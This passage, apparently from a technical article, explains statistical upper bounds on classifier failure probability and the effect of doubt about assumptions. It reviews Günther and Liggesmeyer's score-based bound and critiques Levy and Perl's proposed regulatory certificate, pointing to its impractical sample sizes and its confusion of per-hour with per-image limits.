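The assessor can claim only 85.5% confidence. Running enough tests for a 99% bound raises this to 89.1%, and no number of tests can raise it above 90%. To claim 95% confidence overall, the assessor would need a 99% bound and a doubt of no more than about 4%.

Doubt has an even larger effect on the chance that the next input fails. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that P is at most 0.0001 and knows nothing about the other 1% of cases. In the worst case P is 1 there, and the chance of failure is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01, or about 0.0101, which is about a hundred times the claimed value. If the assessor could show that P would be no higher than 0.02 even with wrong assumptions, the worst-case chance of failure would fall to about 0.0003.

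In *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023) use the same arithmetic to produce one number for a fault tree. Their classifier scores each input and chooses between two classes by the sign of the score. They assume that the scores within each class are normally distributed, and calculate confidence limits for the mean and standard deviation. To get their bound, they multiply the failure probability at these limits by the chance that both limits hold, then add the chance that at least one does not.

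In a simulation with 200 test points from one class, the classifier got 3% wrong, and the bound on its failure probability was 7.3%. The exact 95% bound for six failures in 200 tests is about 5.8%, so assuming a distribution for the scores didn't lower the bound here. That assumption can also fail. In the breast-cancer example, the scores of benign samples failed a test for normality, though those of malignant samples passed. The bound doesn't account for the chance that the assumed distribution is wrong.

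### Certificates for regulators

Laws on AI give little guidance on any of these numbers. According to Levy and Perl, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks (Article 9) and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness (Article 15), but it sets no acceptable failure probability and prescribes no method for demonstrating one. The risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST is voluntary and leaves organisations to define their own risk tolerance.

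In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed a certificate to fill this gap. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer then has to show that an upper bound on the failure probability is below the limit:

1. The developer draws images that the classifier labels correctly and makes many slightly altered copies of each.
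2. For every copy, the developer records the highest score that the classifier gives to a wrong label.
3. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation, the developer uses it to calculate how often an altered copy would get a wrong label.
4. The developer averages the results over all the images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

Their example is an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which they take from aviation. They divide this limit among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, each weighted by how often it occurs. The example contains no test data. They say that Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of images required for 99% confidence, but do not work it out. For a margin of 10⁻⁹, it is

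ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a billion images per second, this would take 73 years. The exact bound would need 4.6 billion tests without a failure. The limit is also per hour, while the method measures failures per image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 in an hour, so if a single wrong label could cause an accident, the limit per image would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The method also starts only from images that the classifier gets right, so it measures resistance to disturbances and leaves out ordinary mistakes, which a bound on P must include. Levy and Perl report that the method's estimates differed by less than 1% from exact counts on small networks for collision avoidance. That is good agreement for common failures, but it is little evidence of accuracy in the far tail of a fitted distribution, where a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies.

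They acknowledge several limits. Industry has not adopted the tools, the authority may choose the wrong disturbances, and random sampling can miss a small region with many failures. The guarantee fails if the scores don't follow a normal distribution, and they often don't when someone adds typing errors to a language model's input. The certificate also lapses when conditions of use change. They call Hoeffding's bound "notoriously conservative" and expect it to reject some systems that are safe enough.

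Aviation is a weaker precedent than the proposal suggests, because Littlewood and Strigini note that the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour excluded software faults, and DO-178C regulates how companies develop and check their software. Levy and Perl's more useful idea is to separate the decision about acceptable risk from the measurement. If a regulator sets the limit in advance, the developer can't choose one that the system happens to meet. With a limit of 0.001 per input instead of 10⁻⁹, and an exact bound instead of Hoeffding's, about 4,600 tests on inputs from real use, all without failure, would be enough for 99% confidence.
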